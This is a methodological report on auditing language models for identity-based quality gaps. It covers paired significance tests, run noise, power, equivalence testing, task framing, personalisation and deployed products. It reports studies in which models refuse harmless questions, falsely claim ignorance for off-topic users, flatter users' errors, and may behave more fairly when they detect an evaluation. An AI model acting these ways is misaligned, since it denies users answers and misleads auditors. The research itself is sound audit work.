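Juniors scored an average of 1.1 points below seniors. Matching each junior with the senior of the same nationality and gender gives nine differences, eight of which favour the senior. The average difference has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so run-to-run chance is unlikely to explain the gap (p ≈ 0.006). The p-value stays below 0.05 even after multiplying it by three to account for the three traits examined, of which experience was one.

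The nine differences calculated from the paper's table all come from the same 1,055 problems, so their spread does not measure how much the gap would change with different problems. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in a particular benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider set of similar questions. The evidence for a junior–senior gap is fairly good for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the standard error could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1 point, depending on how much the effect of seniority varies between problems. Narrowing that range requires the results for each problem, not just the totals.

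GPT-OSS also scored 0.6 points lower for juniors. That is less than a fifth of the gap between Gemini's neutral prompt and its worst-scoring persona, but in the same direction.

### When the baseline loses more answers

GPT-OSS appeared to improve when told about the user. All 18 personas scored 3.4 to 5.7 points above the neutral prompt, and every difference remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. The shared baseline affects these results too, but missing answers are a larger problem. As in Uzor and colleagues' test of the same model, GPT-OSS often ran out of tokens while reasoning. Gupta and colleagues retried the failed answers with the limit raised from 16,384 to 64,000 tokens, which recovered 2,962 of the 6,890 and left 3,928 missing.

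The neutral prompt had 275 missing answers, while the personas had between 177 and 228 each, with an average of 203. The published accuracies are shares of all 1,055 problems, so a missing answer counted as a failure. The table separates missing answers from incorrect ones, using figures calculated from the paper's tables.

| | Neutral prompt | Average persona |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,055 | 1,055 |
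| Missing | 275 | 203 |
| Completed | 780 | 852 |
| Correct | 387 | 435 |
| Overall accuracy | 36.68% | 41.23% |
| Accuracy among completed | 49.62% | 51.06% |

Counting only completed answers shrinks the persona advantage from about 4.5 points to about 1.4. Splitting the overall gap, as for refusals, attributes about 3.4 points to missing answers and 1.1 to accuracy among completed ones. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a difference in how often answers are missing. McNemar's test cannot detect this because it counts missing answers and wrong programs alike as failures.

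The 1.4-point estimate is also flawed because the 780 and the 852 are different sets, and the totals don't show which problems each prompt lost. Hard problems made up about three quarters of all missing answers. If the neutral prompt's additional losses were also mostly hard problems, its completed set was easier, and the calculation understates the persona advantage. On the other hand, an answer may be missing partly because the reasoning went badly, in which case it might have been wrong anyway. The bounds for missing answers, from −21.5 to +23.8 points, are too wide to resolve this.

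The study therefore doesn't show that GPT-OSS writes better code when given information about the user. Testing that would require a higher token limit and the same number of retries for every prompt.

### The noise floor

Before interpreting 118 discordant pairs, an auditor would want to know how many would appear if the neutral prompt were run twice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured this kind of variation for Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions. Even when the software always chose the most probable next word, repeating the same command changed 1.3 percent of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Changing the hardware or the software that served the model changed 2.4 to 2.8 percent. The cause is rounding error, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers.

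Overall accuracy changed by only 0.02 points in the repeated run because almost as many answers became correct as became incorrect. Random sampling greatly increases the number of answers that change between identical runs. On another benchmark, the same team set the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words, to a moderate level so that about 20 percent of answers would change between runs.

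Gupta and colleagues used a low but non-zero temperature and decided that one run was enough after running 30 problems three times per prompt wording and seeing no systematic differences. But 30 problems are too few to show that correctness is stable between runs. The neutral prompt and the persona with the largest drop differed on 11 percent of results. If repeated runs of the same prompt differed that much, only about three of the 30 results would change. Repeated neutral runs on the full benchmark are needed to tell how much of that 11 percent is ordinary variation.

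McNemar's test allows for run noise within a single comparison, since random changes add discordant pairs in both directions. A high noise floor therefore makes small gaps harder to detect but does not invalidate the test on the Indian non-binary junior developer persona. If rerunning the neutral prompt also changed 11 percent of results, the persona probably did not change more answers than chance would, though it could still have made the changes more likely to be failures.

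An audit of a product should use the temperature that the product uses. Setting the temperature to zero removes the noise between runs, but Miller advises against it unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true/false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50 percent and always gets it wrong otherwise. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the questions can't reduce it. In other cases, the average score also shifts.

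### More tasks or more runs

Repeated runs average out chance within each task. They don't help with a second source of uncertainty, which is that an identity may matter more on some tasks than on others. If the auditor tests $n$ tasks and runs each one $K$ times under both identities, Miller's formula for the variance of the measured gap becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\Delta)=\frac{\omega^2+2\sigma^2/K}{n}$$

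Here $\omega^2$ is the item-by-identity variance, or how much the true gap varies from task to task, and $\sigma^2$ is the run variance, or how much the score on one task varies between identical runs. $\sigma^2$ appears twice because the scores for both identities have run noise. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the $\sigma^2$ term.

Suppose that $\omega^2=0.05$ and $2\sigma^2=0.06$, which together would produce about 11 percent discordant pairs. This split is invented, because we can't estimate it from a single run per prompt. An auditor who can collect 2,000 answers per identity could allocate them in several ways.

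| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.74 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.89 points |
| 500 | 4 | 1.14 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1.67 points |

Even an unlimited number of runs on 200 tasks would leave a standard error of 1.58 points, more than twice the error from running 2,000 tasks once each. For a fixed number of answers, adding new tasks reduces the standard error at least as much as rerunning old ones, and the two are equal only if the identity has exactly the same effect on every task.

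Rerunning the same tasks becomes more worthwhile when suitable new tasks run out, or when an expert has to write and check each one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the noise from rerunning models and the noise from the choice of questions across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, run noise was usually larger, so reruns were very useful on existing benchmarks. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing and averaging over many runs reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

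Wang's data compare different models. Task difficulty should usually vary less between two prompts for the same model, so averaging repeated runs might help an identity audit even more. Averaging doesn't always help as much at low temperatures. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions was the larger source of noise at a temperature of 0.2, the setting Gupta and colleagues used. A sensible compromise is to run every task once or twice and rerun a random subset of perhaps 200 tasks ten times, which is enough to estimate $\sigma^2$ and decide how to use the remaining runs.

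### Clustering and mixed models

The 18,990 answers Gemini gave across 18 personas are not independent, because they cover only 1,055 problems. If Gemini answers a problem badly for one junior developer, it probably does so for another. Answers are also related when an auditor tests each task with several wordings or runs. Treating every answer as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

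The usual remedy is a *clustered* standard error, which counts related answers as a group. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors using real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered version was about three times as large. With groups of equal size $m$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

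$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If an audit tests each task with five wordings and four runs, $m$ is 20. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between gaps from the same task, the variance is 6.7 times what the ordinary formula gives, and the standard error is 2.6 times. The auditor can avoid this mistake by averaging all the results for a task into one gap and calculating the standard error from those averages. If tasks come in families, such as several questions about one patient, the auditor should group by family instead.

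A *mixed model* does more with the same data. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST guidance mentioned earlier, recommend this kind of regression for benchmarks. Adapted to an identity audit, it could look like this:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\mu+\beta_i+u_t+v_{ti}$$

The term $\beta_i$ is the average effect of identity $i$, the quantity the auditor wants. The term $u_t$ is how easy task $t$ is for everyone, and $v_{ti}$ is how much easier or harder it is for identity $i$ in particular. The regression treats $u_t$ and $v_{ti}$ as random draws from two distributions and estimates their widths.

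For the developer study, the auditor could replace the 18 separate effects with one for experience, two for nationality and two for gender, then test for interactions. These five effects would be estimated from all the answers, whereas the 18 are estimated from one run each, and testing fewer effects requires less correction for multiple comparisons. Separating $v_{ti}$ from run noise would still require repeated runs.

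The NIST summary gives an example of why that separation matters. The models it examined averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, their scores varied less between runs but more between questions. Rerunning the same questions would therefore improve precision more in an audit based on the arguments, and adding new questions would improve it more in one based on the tables.

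NIST found that mixed models often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages. Those intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed, so it is prudent to report the simple paired gap as well.

### How many tasks an audit needs

Statistical *power* is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80 percent. For one run per prompt, a threshold of 0.05 and a share $p_d$ of discordant pairs, the approximate number of tasks needed to detect a gap $\delta$ is

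$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p_d}{\delta^2}$$

The first number in the bracket comes from the threshold and the second from the desired power.

| True gap | 5% discordant | 11% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 8,600 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,200 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 440 | 960 | 1,700 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. The discordant share matters as much as the number of tasks, and the auditor can estimate it from a small pilot. With a Bonferroni correction for 18 comparisons, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.99, and detecting a two-point gap takes about 4,000 tasks if 11 percent of them are discordant.

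The developer study had a sample size of 1,055. If a persona truly lowered Gemini's accuracy by two points, a single uncorrected test would have about a 50 percent chance of detecting it, and the corrected test about 15 percent. The 17 personas that failed the corrected test may therefore include several with real gaps. After correction, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 3.9 points or more, and the one gap that passed was 3.6 points. When a study has low power, a gap that passes a strict threshold is usually inflated by chance, so a repeat would probably find a smaller one.

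Dropping tasks that the model always or never gets right avoids ceiling and floor effects, and it also saves money. Kübler and colleagues found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark never changed between right and wrong in ten noisy runs. Removing them would cut the cost by almost half and lose only a small part of the signal. The gap would be larger on the remaining tasks than on the full benchmark, so the auditor should convert it to a full-benchmark figure before reporting how much an identity matters overall.

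### Showing that there is no gap

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two users get equally good help. A test with 50 tasks will miss most gaps, so a nonsignificant result may only reflect the small sample. To support a claim of no gap, the auditor first sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The standard method is *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. One tests whether the gap is above the lower margin, and the other tests whether it is below the upper margin. Both are significant at the 5 percent level when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the margins.

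The Spanish male senior developer persona had the smallest gap from the neutral prompt in the Gemini results, at −0.19 points (p = 0.92). The standard error is about 1.0 point, so the 90 percent interval runs from −1.8 to +1.5. That interval supports equivalence within two points but not within one. Since this was the smallest gap among 18 personas, its size is probably due partly to luck.

A real difference can also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared each of 12 models across the two languages, with an equivalence margin of ten points. Four models differed under McNemar's test, but none of those differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the paired equivalence test. A ten-point margin would be far too wide for most identity audits. The margin should depend on the harm a gap would do, so a medical assistant needs a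 tighter one than a puzzle benchmark.

Claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard even in ordinary benchmarking. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none declared a numerical margin in advance. The paper also compared 1,707 sets of benchmark results from compressed and original models. In 145 comparisons, both versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they answered different questions correctly. An audit that finds no average gap should therefore also report the share of discordant pairs, both between identities and between repeated runs of the same prompt.

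If the true gap is zero, the number of tasks needed for 80 percent power with margin $m$ is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

If paired outcomes differ on 11 percent of tasks and the true gap is zero, an equivalence test with 80 percent power needs about 2,400 tasks for a two-point margin and about 9,400 for a one-point margin. These figures use a normal quantile of 1.28. Singh's published formula uses 0.84, which gives only about 60 percent power because both one-sided tests have to succeed. If the true gap is one point, a two-point margin needs about 6,800 tasks.

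Choosing a margin after seeing the results would defeat its purpose. An auditor who did not declare one beforehand can instead report the tightest margin that the data support, which is 1.8 points for the Spanish male senior developer. Readers can then decide whether a gap of that size would matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, takes this approach.

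## Telling a quality gap from a changed reading of the task

An auditor who has ruled out chance as the cause of a gap still doesn't know how the description of the user caused it. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A model correctly named Christopher Cockerell when asked which boat builder invented the hovercraft. When the question came with a description of the user as a professional swimmer from Colombia, the model replied that the question did not seem related to the user's background, and gave no name. The model could answer correctly, but the description had changed the *task framing*, which is what the model takes the task to be, including whom it is for and its purpose.

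An extra instruction may fix a misread task but is less likely to fix poor reasoning, so knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. The cause doesn't excuse the result, though, because the swimmer still got no answer to a simple question.

### How a description changes the task

A model may answer as if it were the person described. In another of Akpinar and colleagues' examples, an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge. The model replied "my knowledge is focused on dentistry" and never mentioned the Danube. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the term *role confusion* for a similar mistake, in which a model replies as a character in the user's story instead of as an assistant. In that paper, the mistake was a side effect of training a model to flatter users less, and a further round of training substantially reduced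 it. Role confusion is always an error, but it does little harm if the reply still gives the correct answer.

A model also serves users worse when it treats their question as irrelevant to them, as happened to the swimmer. People often ask about things outside their work, and being a swimmer is no reason to think someone doesn't want to know who invented the hovercraft.

Simplifying an answer can help the user, so it is a quality gap only when it removes something the user needed. For example, a model would create a gap if it told a user who left school at fourteen only that a coat costs "a little less than $200" when the user needed the exact price.

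A model may also infer a user's purpose from their stated identity. When a user described as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model responded by refusing to help with illegal activities, which is plainly worse service. But a vet who asks for a safe dose of a painkiller may well mean a dose for a dog, and it is sensible to interpret the question that way. The right answer to the vet's question depends on who is asking, so the question doesn't belong in an audit of correctness.

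Finally, a model may treat the prompt as a test. "I am a Black woman", followed by an arithmetic problem, looks more like a fairness experiment than a normal request. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) notes that leading models can often recognise evaluations. If a model treats users more equally when it recognises a test, the audit will understate the gap that real users experience. This is a measurement error, so there is no need to ask whether the model adapted reasonably to the user.

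### On-topic and off-topic users

Akpinar and colleagues put first-person descriptions before questions from five datasets. TriviaQA and SimpleQA have questions with short factual answers, PubMedQA has biomedical research questions answered with yes, no or maybe, TabFact has statements about Wikipedia tables to be judged true or false, and GPQA has expert-written multiple-choice science questions. They used two classifiers to remove questions that might be subjective, which left between 439 and about 1,000 in each dataset.

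For each question, the model under test wrote an on-topic description of somebody likely to ask it. The off-topic descriptions, such as "An aspiring shipbroker", were drawn at random from a public collection. The differences were largest on PubMedQA.

| Accuracy on PubMedQA | No description | On-topic user | Off-topic user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
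| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

The off-topic description significantly lowered accuracy for all six models, and the on-topic one significantly raised it for Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 (McNemar's test).

The effect was smaller on other datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed on TriviaQA, scoring 92.8 percent with no user description, 92.9 percent for on-topic users and 92.3 percent for off-topic ones. But Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 87.6 to 60.0 percent on the same questions when the user was off-topic. No model changed significantly on GPQA, but it had only 439 questions, so a difference of a few points would be easy to miss. Overall, the off-topic description significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of the 30 combinations of model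 and dataset. Akpinar and colleagues did not report correcting for multiple tests, but chance alone would produce only about one such drop.

The on-topic gains are harder to interpret because a description can contain a hint. For example, the description paired with a question about where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine mentioned research in German universities, which narrows down the answer. There was also no placebo text, so part of any difference from the bare question may come from adding a sentence. The added sentence doesn't explain why off-topic users got so much worse answers than on-topic ones.

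Off-topic user descriptions can produce a gap between groups, even though being off-topic depends on the question and is not a social identity. A swimmer's description, for example, would be on-topic for a question about swimming. Suppose 90 percent of van drivers' descriptions and 50 percent of nurses' are off-topic for a benchmark, and an off-topic description lowers accuracy by ten points. The model's accuracy will then average four points lower for the drivers than for the nurses, even if their job affects its answers in no other way.

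### What went wrong in the answers

To find out why accuracy changed, Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a model was right either with a description of an off-topic user or with no user description, but not both. One of the researchers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the responses into overlapping categories.

| What the response did | Cases out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Claimed not to know the answer | 868 |
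| Noted a mismatch between user and question | 565 |
| Withheld the answer because of the user's presumed intent | 229 |
| Declined because the question was irrelevant to the user | 206 |
| Refused a harmless question on ethical grounds | 65 |
| Took on the user's identity | 35 |

The researchers selected cases where the result had changed, so these rates are not failure rates for ordinary use. Within the sample, literal role-play was rare, at under 2 percent, while claims of ignorance were common. Many of those claims were false, since the same model had answered correctly without the description.

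Most of the categories describe refusals, which the study's accuracy scores count as wrong answers. The drop for Claude 3 Sonnet on PubMedQA therefore combines refusals with incorrect answers. Its score of 18.1 percent is well below the 33 percent expected from guessing at random among yes, no and maybe, so the model must often have avoided giving a definite answer. Separating refusals from accuracy on answered questions would show how much incorrect information these users received.

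The researchers also tried more specific user descriptions on the three Claude models. On TriviaQA, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 78.3 percent for sceptical users and 49.4 percent for credulous ones. It often lectured the credulous users about critical thinking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues likewise found condescending answers from Claude 3 Opus. Users with a basic reading level got less accurate answers in some tests. On GPQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.5 percent for them and 53.8 percent for advanced readers, though the direct comparison between the two reading levels was not marked as significant for every model or dataset.

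Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not stable everywhere either, as its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 31.5 percent to 16.0 percent for users described as sceptical and 14.5 percent for those described as credulous. These descriptions convey attitudes as well as identities, and the attitudes may matter more. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), nearly all of the drop in accuracy on philosophy questions came from stating the user's opinion, which lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points without personal context and 15 with it.

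### An instruction to answer objectively

All the results above come from tests that included a countermeasure, a system prompt telling the models that they were "an objective question-answering assistant" and asking for accurate, clear and concise responses. Akpinar and colleagues chose this prompt after testing the Claude models with and without it.

On SimpleQA, the instruction reduced the relative change in accuracy caused by the off-topic description from 89 to 58 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 22 to 0.3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also reduced the smaller effects of on-topic descriptions, for example from 4.5 to 1.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA.

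On SimpleQA, a short general instruction removed nearly all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reaction to off-topic users, which is good evidence that framing had caused it there. Much of Claude 3 Sonnet's reaction remained, and on PubMedQA Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost about nine points for off-topic users with the instruction. A product without such an instruction might have larger gaps than the main results suggest.

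### Newer models

*Who's Asking?* tested six old models. Claude 3 Sonnet, which had the largest drops, dates from early 2024, and the newest came out in the first half of 2025.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* covers more recent models. A judge scored 13 models from 0 to 100 on keeping irrelevant personal details out of their answers. With no user profile, the models scored almost exactly 100, since they had no personal details to mention. With a profile, GPT-5.4 scored 86, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11. Some answers turned a factual question into personal advice. Yet profiles lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by at most 4.3 percent, so a model can misread the task and still get most of the facts right.

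*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3. Before asking a health question, a simulated user revealed details such as a first language, level of education or insurance status. In some conditions, more than 17 percent of the answers that had been good without this earlier conversation became bad. Other answers improved, so the total share that changed was higher.

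That 17 percent is weak evidence of a quality gap. The figure includes only answers that started out good, so ordinary variation between runs would produce some losses even if the user's details had no effect. Kondrup and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of those details from the effect of a longer conversation. Insurance status can also legitimately change health advice. Neither study compares on-topic with off-topic users, so it remains unclear whether current models would show the same large drops on PubMedQA.

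### Diagnostic tests

An auditor who finds a gap can change one feature of the prompts for both identities and measure the gap again.

| Test | Result that would point to framing |
|---|---|
| Have the model restate the task before answering | The restatement differs between identities, and the gap is largest where it differs |
| Require the answer in a fixed form, such as a price or a letter | The gap shrinks |
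| Say that the description is only background | The gap shrinks |
| Move the description from the user's message to stored memory | The gap changes although the information is the same |
| Match the description to the topic of the question | The gap appears only for off-topic users |
| Score facts separately from reading level | Reading level differs but the facts do not |
| Tell the model that the prompt is an evaluation | The gap shrinks |

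The auditor should test the change in the gap directly. Suppose identity B scores 6 points below A in the original prompts and 2 points below once the prompt says that the description is background, with a standard error of 1.5 points each time. The first gap is statistically significant and the second is not, which makes it tempting to conclude that the sentence removed the gap. But the reduction is

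$$6-2=4\text{ points, with a standard error of }\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2}\approx2.1$$

if the two estimates are independent, so it falls just short of significance (p ≈ 0.06). Using the same tasks in both versions and calculating the reduction task by task will usually give a more precise answer.

An auditor can ask the model to restate the task. A restatement such as "explain discounts to a beginner" would be direct evidence that the model read the task differently. But the request changes the prompt and may itself correct the misunderstanding, so the auditor should also keep a version without it. A response that merely mentions the user's identity is weak evidence of a changed reading. In Gupta and colleagues' study of code, such mentions became less common as problems got harder, so they may partly reflect how much room a model has for pleasantries.

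Requiring the model to choose a lettered answer leaves it less room to lecture or decline. It also hides details the model would omit from a free-form answer, so a quality gap may shrink because the test has become less sensitive. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, 2026) reports that superficial choices in prompt wording accounted for most of the variance in fairness scores and could reverse the conclusions. The auditor should therefore score the same fact in both the free-form and multiple-choice answers.

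A stronger version of this test has the model first consider whether it needs the user's details. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, this step raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 16 to 91, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 22 to 81. It improved completeness much less. GPT-5.4 mini included 87 percent of the useful options in its advice when it knew nothing about the user, 39 percent when it had a profile and memories, and 45 percent when it had them and took the extra step. Removing visible references to the user therefore does not necessarily restore the useful options that the answer left out.

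One test is to move the description of the user. *Position is Power* (2025) offers a suitable design, placing the same demographic identity in either the system prompt or the user's message. The way software presents memories also matters. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted memories by area of life instead of listing them together, without changing the memories themselves. Their best method reduced inappropriate use of memories by 8.8 percent on average across seven models. Moving the description also changes its distance from the question, so this test is weak evidence by itself.

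**Matching the topic.** The auditor can give two identities questions from both of their fields, as in this invented example.

| Accuracy | Medical questions | Shipping questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Shipbroker | 66% | 76% | 71% |

Both users do ten points better in their own field than in the other's, after allowing for differences between the two sets of questions. Their averages still differ by four points even though each user was on-topic equally often, so topic mismatch does not explain that difference. Testing only medical questions would have produced a 14-point gap.

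A memory that seems relevant to the question but isn't can do more harm than one that is plainly unrelated. Pulipaka and colleagues chose memories that a model might wrongly connect with the question. When they swapped memories at random between questions, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. An audit should therefore include descriptions loosely related to the question as well as unrelated ones.

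*The Biased Oracle* (2025) found that medical explanations from GPT and Claude models became more complex as the patient's education increased. Claude's explanations for patients with a high school education or less were at roughly a seventh-grade reading level. Explanations were still often harder to read than public health guidance recommends, so more simplification could have helped. But *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) describes consistent evidence that simplifying text tends to make it less accurate and omit information. The auditor should list the necessary facts in advance and check every explanation for them, whatever its reading level.

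*Value Leakage* (2026) found in one experiment that a note saying the prompt was an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models tested. The researchers infer that the original bias probably did not come from models already treating the prompt as a test, because the note would have had little effect if they had been. Asking a model whether it recognises a test is less reliable. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could do no better than chance on another.

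### The dispute over personalisation

A quality gap is usually easy to identify when questions have one correct answer, but harder to identify in open-ended advice, as Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) show in *Stereotype or Personalization?*. They sent seven chatbots about 120,000 requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations. Some requests stated the user's race, for example by adding "keep in mind, I am Black", while others hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning organisations and activities associated with a racial group.

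When Asian, Black or Hispanic users stated their race, the chatbots recommended places where more people shared it. Mentioning organisations and activities associated with a race had a smaller but consistently significant effect, and dialect had a minimal one. When asked afterwards whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots generally did not disclose that it had.

One argument for adaptation comes from the same experiment. When the model had no information about a user's race, its recommendations resembled those it gave users who said they were White. Ignoring identity therefore didn't produce neutral advice, and users of other races had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that suited them.

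Many people also want personal advice. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had described their ideal AI system in 2023. The share who wanted personalised guidance rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025.

The argument against adapting answers to a user's identity is about adaptation the user didn't ask for. A student who mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities has not asked for a list of historically Black universities, and may not be Black. Even users who state their race may get a narrow selection. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8 percent of the cities' Black residents, compared with more than 50 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

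Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74 out of 100 when it used preferences they had stated or ratings they had given, and at 53 when it used inferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits. In blind comparisons of four models, they chose the one whose system prompt described them 17.7 percent of the time and the generic model 22.0 percent of the time. The personalised answers were shorter, which explains much of the difference, and the underlying Llama 3.1 models are old. Still, adding personal information did not make the answers more appealing to the people it described.

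Newer work suggests that users may lose options they would have wanted. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, a profile reduced the share of useful options in GPT-5.4's advice from 87 to 34 percent, and in Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86 to 40 percent. The researchers counted only options useful to that particular user. Which ones disappeared depended partly on gender, age and physical health. This measure favours long lists, and some people would rather have three good suggestions than ten. But if women and men with the same needs lose different options, they are not getting equally complete help.

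Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, use "over-personalization" for irrelevant references to the user, excessive agreement and repetitive answers. Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26 to 61 percent, but some decline was inevitable because a model without memories has none to misuse. The drop in GPT-4o mini's score for resisting users' factual errors, from 81 to 39 out of 100 with a simple memory system, is more telling. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes the same problem of answers that follow a user's earlier statements instead of the truth, which no preference for personal advice justifies.

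In practice, it is hard to get a model to use personal information only when it helps. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* asked models and people whether a stored preference should affect the answer to a new request. For instance, a preference for music with a strong rhythm should not affect a request for something to fall asleep to. When the preference was irrelevant, people recognised this 86 percent of the time and GPT-5 only 12 percent, even though the model's prompt included an instruction to consider relevance.

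Crude filters can stop a model from misusing memories, but they also block helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories whose wording closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, inappropriate use fell from 50 percent of cases to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 percent. Some models balance these two errors better without a filter. Claude Opus 4.5 misused memories in 18 percent of the difficult cases and failed to use helpful ones properly in only 2 percent, while GPT-4o misused them in 13 percent and failed to use helpful ones in 53 percent.

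## Testing a deployed product and real conversations

Most of the experiments described so far used a program to send prompts directly to a model through its application programming interface (API). People who open ChatGPT or Claude use a product built around a model. The product adds a system prompt and often stored memory, and it can screen requests and pass some of them to a different model. A gap measured through the API may therefore be larger, smaller or absent in the product.

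### What the product adds

A system prompt can correct a problem in a model's responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on its tests of the new models, describes worse responses than before in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website. Anyone who tested the model without that prompt would have found a problem that most users of the website no longer encountered.

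The way a product stores facts about the user also affects how much its responses stereotype. ChatGPT could learn a name from its memory or from Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. Eloundou and colleagues published the message that ChatGPT wrapped around this profile, which told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99 percent of requests. Outsiders can reproduce that message through the API, but they could not perfectly simulate memory. In GPT-4o mini, the rate of harmful stereotypes was about twice as high when the name was in memory as when it was in Custom Instructions. The two rates were closely correlated across tasks (0.94), so an outsider using Custom Instructions would have identified the tasks most prone to stereotyping but underestimated how often it occurred.

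Products also change without changing their names. With OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update in August, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while the coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. Free users got a different model. An auditor who recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not know which version had answered. The name "Gemini" is even less specific, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists separate cards for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, updated six weeks apart.

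### When a weaker model answers

Claude Fable 5 is an example of how answers can get worse without a refusal. Anthropic released it to the public in June 2026 with separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screened requests. If a classifier flagged a request as involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they sometimes flagged harmless requests, and most biology and chemistry questions went to Opus. Fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved any switch to Opus.

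The switch could make a noticeable difference. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, to those from Opus-class models about 80 percent of the time. The comparisons measured preference rather than correctness, but they covered a subject on which Fable's users would usually have received Opus's answer.

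Anthropic explains that the API blocked the same requests by default and returned a reason, though developers could choose to have Opus answer. An auditor using the API's default would therefore have recorded a refusal where someone using the app got a weaker answer.

Anthropic describes these triggers as topics and does not say that a user's identity affects them. Groups that ask about different topics could still get the weaker model at different rates. Suppose Fable is right 90 percent of the time and Opus 80 percent, and the product switches 20 percent of biologists' requests to Opus but 2 percent of historians'. Biologists then get 88.0 percent correct answers and historians 89.8 percent, even though the product would handle the same question the same way for either group.

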